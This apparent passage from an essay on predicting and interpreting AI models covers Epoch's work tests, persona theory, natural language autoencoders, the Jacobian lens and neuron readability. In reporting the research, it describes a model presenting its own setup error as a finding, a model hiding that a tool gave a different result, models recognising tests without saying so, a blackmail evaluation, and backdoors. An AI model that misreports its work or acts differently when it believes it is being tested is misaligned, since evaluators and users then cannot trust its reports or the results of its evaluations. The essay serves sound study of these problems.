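The length of task that models complete half the time grew 240-fold over this period, from four minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio hardly changed. The models improved greatly, but their failures still followed a different pattern from people's. Mineault and colleagues think people do better on long tasks because they monitor their own work and recover from errors. Part of the human figure may instead come from pooling people of different skill, since beginners fail early and experts finish almost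 anything.

### Newer models at real work

Epoch AI tests current models on tasks from its staff's work and grades the results by the standards it sets for employees. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it.

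In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard. Two of them were at the top of Epoch's index, so the best benchmark scores did not guarantee acceptable work.

In the October figures, a model that meets 65% of the requirements may have met the easier ones. Epoch also removed a simple charting task from that round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and dropping tasks once models succeed at them makes progress look slower than it is.

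The failures look less alien than the walk to the car wash. In October, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on open-ended work that needed judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, describes something similar with its successor in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). The model rebuilt a notoriously hard 1941 literature course as a website, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but joyless, and its confident readings of poems ignored what W. H. Auden, who taught the course, had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had not caught any of them on its own.

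Many capable people produce cluttered charts and dull courses, so these lapses fit a difference in degree better than the older errors do. The combination is still strange, because someone who could do months of scholarship and programming without a major error would normally also notice that the result was tedious to read. Mollick admits that a weakness in the model is sometimes hard to tell from a difference in taste or an unclear request.

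### Predicting from character

Some researchers think that human psychology is a good guide to models despite their strange errors. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in the first stage of training, because to predict a story or a forum discussion it has to represent what the people in it believe and want. Later training refines one of these characters, the helpful "Assistant", which is the one users mainly deal with. We can then predict the Assistant much as we predict a character in a novel, by asking what someone with those traits would do.

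This idea helps explain some surprising results. Training a model to slip security flaws into code also led it to express a wish to harm people. The same examples did not have this effect when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. The two cases imply different things about the person writing the code, since someone who hides flaws is probably malicious and someone who writes them on request is not.

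Mistakes such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 may not rule out that a model is simulating a humanlike character, though they seem to count against it. Marks and colleagues compare them to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know any better. Neither would show that the author had stopped trying to write a believable character. Similarly, a network may simulate a knowledgeable assistant without being able to do it well. On this view, a model's intentions are humanlike, but its abilities may fail where no person's would.

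Character is therefore a better guide to what a model will try to do than to whether it will succeed. Researchers could also make the theory untestable by attributing every humanlike act to the character and every other act to the network. Marks and colleagues avoid this in principle by stating that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against their theory.

The main rival is the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction. On this view, the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet. An actor can depart from the script, so knowing the character would not be enough to predict the system. Marks and colleagues also describe a middle position, in which training produces a simple mechanism that switches between characters. This mechanism might keep choosing whichever character holds the user's attention,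 even if no character aims to do so.

The evidence does not settle the matter. Outside a conversation format, models mostly continue text as they did before later training, with no sign of a hidden agenda. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting, it treated the words as part of a computer file and completed the file. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a dangerous one, it gave the outcome that led to the harmless task a probability of 88% and the other 1%. The version before later training usually treated the two as about equally likely. Something like the Assistant's preferences had therefore affected the user's words as well as the Assistant's own lines.

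The character may also be unstable. *The Assistant Axis* reports that training ties models only loosely to their default persona, and Marks and colleagues mention that emotional conversations can make a model drift away from it. They are unsure whether character will remain a useful guide to behavior as developers expand post-training, though they noticed no decline in its usefulness in 2025. Their account concerns motives and manner more than understanding, so a system with a thoroughly human character could still get physics problems right and wrong for different reasons than a human would.

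### One failure, four forecasts

In one of Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other models. It had to set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may produce. According to Hong and colleagues, it set the budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone might have tried to predict this in at least four ways.

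The simplest method is to treat the system as a person. A competent researcher who saw that a fifth of the answers were missing would suspect the setup first, so this method predicts that GPT-6 Astra would catch the problem. Picturing a hasty beginner, who might mistake a fault in the equipment for a discovery, gives the opposite prediction. The forecast therefore depends on which person one pictures, and the same model can resemble an expert on one step and a beginner on the next. The method is more useful for predicting what happens afterwards. If the Assistant's character is honest and helpful, it will probably admit the error when someone points out the budget.

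A second method is to predict a model's failures from its training data. Mineault and colleagues argue that models are less capable where data are scarce, and that people rarely write down how they monitor their own thinking. Scientific papers report findings but seldom describe how someone realised that a run was broken. This suggests that a model will be better at writing up results than at doubting them. But many programmers ask online why their output stops halfway, which suggests the opposite. The method worked well for the small model that could not finish a nearly solved sliding puzzle, because the researcher knew exactly how rare such boards were in its data. For a commercial model, researchers can use it to identify likely weak spots, but not to estimate how often the model will fail.

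The third method is to inspect the network. A researcher could check whether GPT-6 Astra's activations mark an answer as cut short when the model reads the empty results. If the model represented this fact but left it out of its report, an instruction to check for cut-off answers would probably help; otherwise, someone would have to supply the fact. This method needs access to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial model normally lack. If models are the "motley mix" that Beckmann and Queloz describe, a mechanism might also detect the problem in one run, only for another mechanism to override it in the next.

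The last method is to sample the system's behaviour. Epoch could repeat the pilot many times with a budget that is ample, tight or far too low, and count how often the model's output attributes missing answers to the budget. Only this one of the four methods measures a rate directly, but establishing a low rate takes many runs. Twenty runs without an error would still be compatible with a true error rate of 14%, and lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 error-free runs.

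Sampling also covers only the conditions that someone thought to try. A model that recognizes a low budget might still misread answers that went missing because a connection failed. A person would see these as much the same problem. If the model differs from people only in degree, success with one is good evidence that it will handle the other, and Epoch could skip the second set of runs. If it differs in kind, Epoch would need to test both, and the other three methods could help it decide which further faults to try.

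## Interpreting systems whose concepts may differ from ours

Researchers who look inside a network to predict what it will do have to describe their findings in words. When they use a probe, they choose the description before they look. To find out whether a model represents an answer as cut short, for example, a researcher labels some answers "complete" and others "cut short", then trains the probe to predict the label from the model's activations. But cut-off answers also tend to be shorter, so the probe might succeed even if the model only distinguishes long answers from short ones. The researcher would then mislabel the model's distinction. A probe also cannot find a distinction that nobody thought to label.

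Two newer methods, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, start from the activations and use a language model to supply the words. Researchers don't have to guess in advance which concept to look for, but they still assume the model can express it in human language.

### From activations to text and back

A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description, then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one for each of three Claude models. The method has four steps:

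1. **Record.** While the target model reads a text, researchers record the list of numbers it computes for one token at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. **Describe.** A second model, the verbalizer, receives these numbers in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. **Rebuild.** A third model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a new list of numbers.
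4. **Compare.** The squared distance between the two lists is the reconstruction error. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lower the error, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The researchers convert the error into a score:

*score = 1 − (average error / average squared distance from the mean activation)*

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean activation every time, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and their mean, and 0.15 between the activations and their reconstructions, the score is 0.7. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

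The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. At first the verbalizer produces nonsense, because it has never received such numbers as input. The researchers therefore first trained both on short summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be tracking at the end of a passage. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Together with a penalty during later training, it also kept the descriptions readable. The descriptions are in human terms because the first summaries were, so their readability is not evidence that the model's concepts are human.

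The descriptions do capture something that affects the output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model started the second line, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the line with "rabbit". The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time.

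### What the reconstruction error shows

A high error has more ordinary explanations than content that human language cannot express. The score was still rising by about the same amount each time the length of training doubled, so some of the missing content was probably content that the verbalizer had not yet learned to describe. Five hundred tokens may also be too few. A description of a face at that length leaves out a great deal, though nothing about the face is beyond human concepts. To show that some content is untranslatable, researchers would have to find something that affected what the model did and stayed missing however much training and space they allowed.

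A low error can also mislead, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score went up. To check the final versions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

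Even without a code, a good score does not show that a person would understand what the activation represents. The reconstructor is a partial copy of the target model, so it probably has the same concepts, including any that people lack. For example, Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that responds to only some overturned expectations. A list of examples could activate that feature in the reconstructor and produce a low error, but a human reader would still not know what the examples had in common. A stricter test would have people use the description to predict which new inputs would produce a similar activation.

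Descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy for verifying any single claim.

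Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that some information may be "unverbalizable". A model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it. The trigger could be an ordinary English word, so people may have a concept for something that a model cannot put into words.

### States that are ready to become words

The Jacobian lens finds activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues calculate a Jacobian, a large grid of numbers describing how a small change to an activation at one layer would change the numbers in the final layer, at the same token and at every later one. They average this grid over a thousand prompts to keep the effects that hold in general, since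 an activation in a single text may favour a word only because of the particular context.

Apart from a rescaling step, the lens then scores every word in the model's vocabulary with

*scores = W × J × h*

where *h* is the activation, *J* is the averaged Jacobian and *W* is the model's own last step, which turns numbers into a score for each token. The words with the highest scores are the readout.

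In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. It copied the sentence, and the top word in the readout at several layers was "orange". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The researchers also asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The readout showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they swapped the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

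These patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but the rest may still include concepts familiar to humans. For example, the model correctly continued a story in the past tense even though "past" did not appear in the readout. "Past" did appear when the same story was preceded by a question about when the events happened. An ordinary grammatical property can therefore guide the model's output without being available for the model to name.

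The small share that the lens reads also affects the model's answers far more than the rest does. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of various concepts into the part the lens can read, about 6 to 7% of the variation, and the rest, then repeated the swap of one answer for another on each part. Swapping the readable part put the new answer among the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. An autoencoder could therefore score 0.9 and still miss the part of an activation that determines what the model reports.

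The lens depends more on shared vocabulary than the autoencoder does, because it can only name concepts that have a single token. It shows "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, as two separate words. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves out how the three are related. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. These could be concepts beyond human language, but they could also be noise, concepts without a one-token name or content the researchers have failed to recognize, and the researchers cannot tell which.

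### New words for a model's concepts

Researchers could coin new words for a model's concepts instead of forcing them into existing ones. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and models have different concepts. For example, researchers found a unit in a network whose activity roughly matched how positive a text was, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name can lead people to assume that the unit matches the human concept of sentiment. A new name, such as "sentiment-M" with M for "machine", would remind them that it may not.

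Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may be able to replace any new word, but they argue that new words make communication practical. People could manage without the word "house", but they would have to describe one every time and could not form words like "houseboat". This claim is weaker than the paper's title, "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary". Their best example of a gap in human vocabulary comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to four top grandmasters, and the grandmasters were able to learn them.

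A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. To add a new word, the researchers train only that word's numbers and leave everything else fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. In one experiment, they tried to capture what Gemma, a Google model, treats as a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and rated them. The researchers then trained a new word, "good-M", to make Gemma produce answers like the ones it had rated highest.

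When asked for an "extremely good-M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma gave an enthusiastic one. It responded to a request for an "extremely not good-M" recipe by refusing to provide unsafe recipes, although its training had never used the word with "not". Gemma often gave refusals its lowest ratings, so the new word had revealed something about its standards. Its average rating was 3.8 out of 5 for the "extremely good-M" answers and 3.2 for the others, a modest difference partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4.

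In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple behaviours and then asked Gemma what each word meant. To check its replies, they replaced each new word with the description or synonym Gemma gave and measured the effect. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples each replacement closed. A figure above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the examples.

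| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some synonyms, which the researchers call "machine-only synonyms", would puzzle a person. In an earlier, informal trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not learned the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

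Models and people do use this word differently, but the behaviour it produces is brevity, which people understand well. Both models come from Google, so similar training might explain why they share the quirk. Other odd synonyms may be artifacts of the method. For example, Gemma suggested "exact" and "precise" as synonyms for the word trained to produce short answers, and the researchers had started that word's training from the numbers that represent "accurate".

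The researchers chose all seven behaviours and could already name them, so the experiment does not show that a new word can capture an unfamiliar concept. But it shows that a word can have the intended effect on a model while misleading a person. For the same reason, a low reconstruction error is weak evidence of human understanding.

### How readable the parts of a network are

These methods would matter less if people could read a network's own parts directly. Researchers had largely given up on this because individual units, or neurons, seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard explanation was *superposition*, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so each neuron represents several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained substitute features, like those they used to trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

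In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. The most famous mixed neuron, in an early image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data.

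Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's activity in terms of neurons can take as few active parts as describing it with one common kind of substitute feature.

If these findings hold up, some of what looked alien was a familiar property that researchers had described badly, as with the network that multiplies. Changing a neuron's label from "cats or cars" to "V shape", for example, replaces a strange category with an ordinary one. But people decide whether a neuron has one main function by finding a label that fits, and a label can fit most of the cases they examine while missing what the neuron does in the rest.

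Critics think Cammarata's essay is too hopeful. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because people could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how the billions of connections between them produce an answer.

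Translations into text can be useful even if nobody can trace all those connections. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of its activations suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. That led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still recommend reading the descriptions for broad themes and checking any hypothesis with other methods.

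### When written reasoning leaves something out

Developers can also read what a model writes, including any reasoning before its answer. This text is already in human language, but it can leave out important information. In one of the autoencoder studies, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had given a different result. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate trace of its features supported this.

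A more serious omission concerns tests of a model's behaviour, which are less informative if the model recognizes them as tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript for signs of such recognition. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they found signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model's written output never mentioned a test. In an evaluation that tempted the model to blackmail someone, however, the written output showed recognition more often than the descriptions did. The researchers had sampled only a small part of each long transcript, so neither source can replace the other.

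Translations may also become less reliable as models change. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki warns that no one is prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. If AI keeps developing as it has, Pachocki expects jumps in capability over the next few years at least as large as those since 2023. Labels that researchers have checked on today's models may not fit those later models.

Labels can be wrong in current models too. The search for signs of test recognition flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. People easily distinguish taking a test from talking about one, but the model, the verbalizer, or the program that graded the descriptions may have confused the two.

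To check whether a label such as "recognizes a test" is accurate, researchers need examples that mention tests without being tests, such as a casual conversation about exams, and real tests that look like ordinary work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made some real tests look ordinary by rewriting their questions as everyday requests. A multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. Across 11 evaluations, the signs of recognition became less common or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This supports the label, but the rewriting varied only how realistic the questions looked to people and to Claude. If the model also relies on cues that people would not notice, researchers could leave those cues in place without knowing it.
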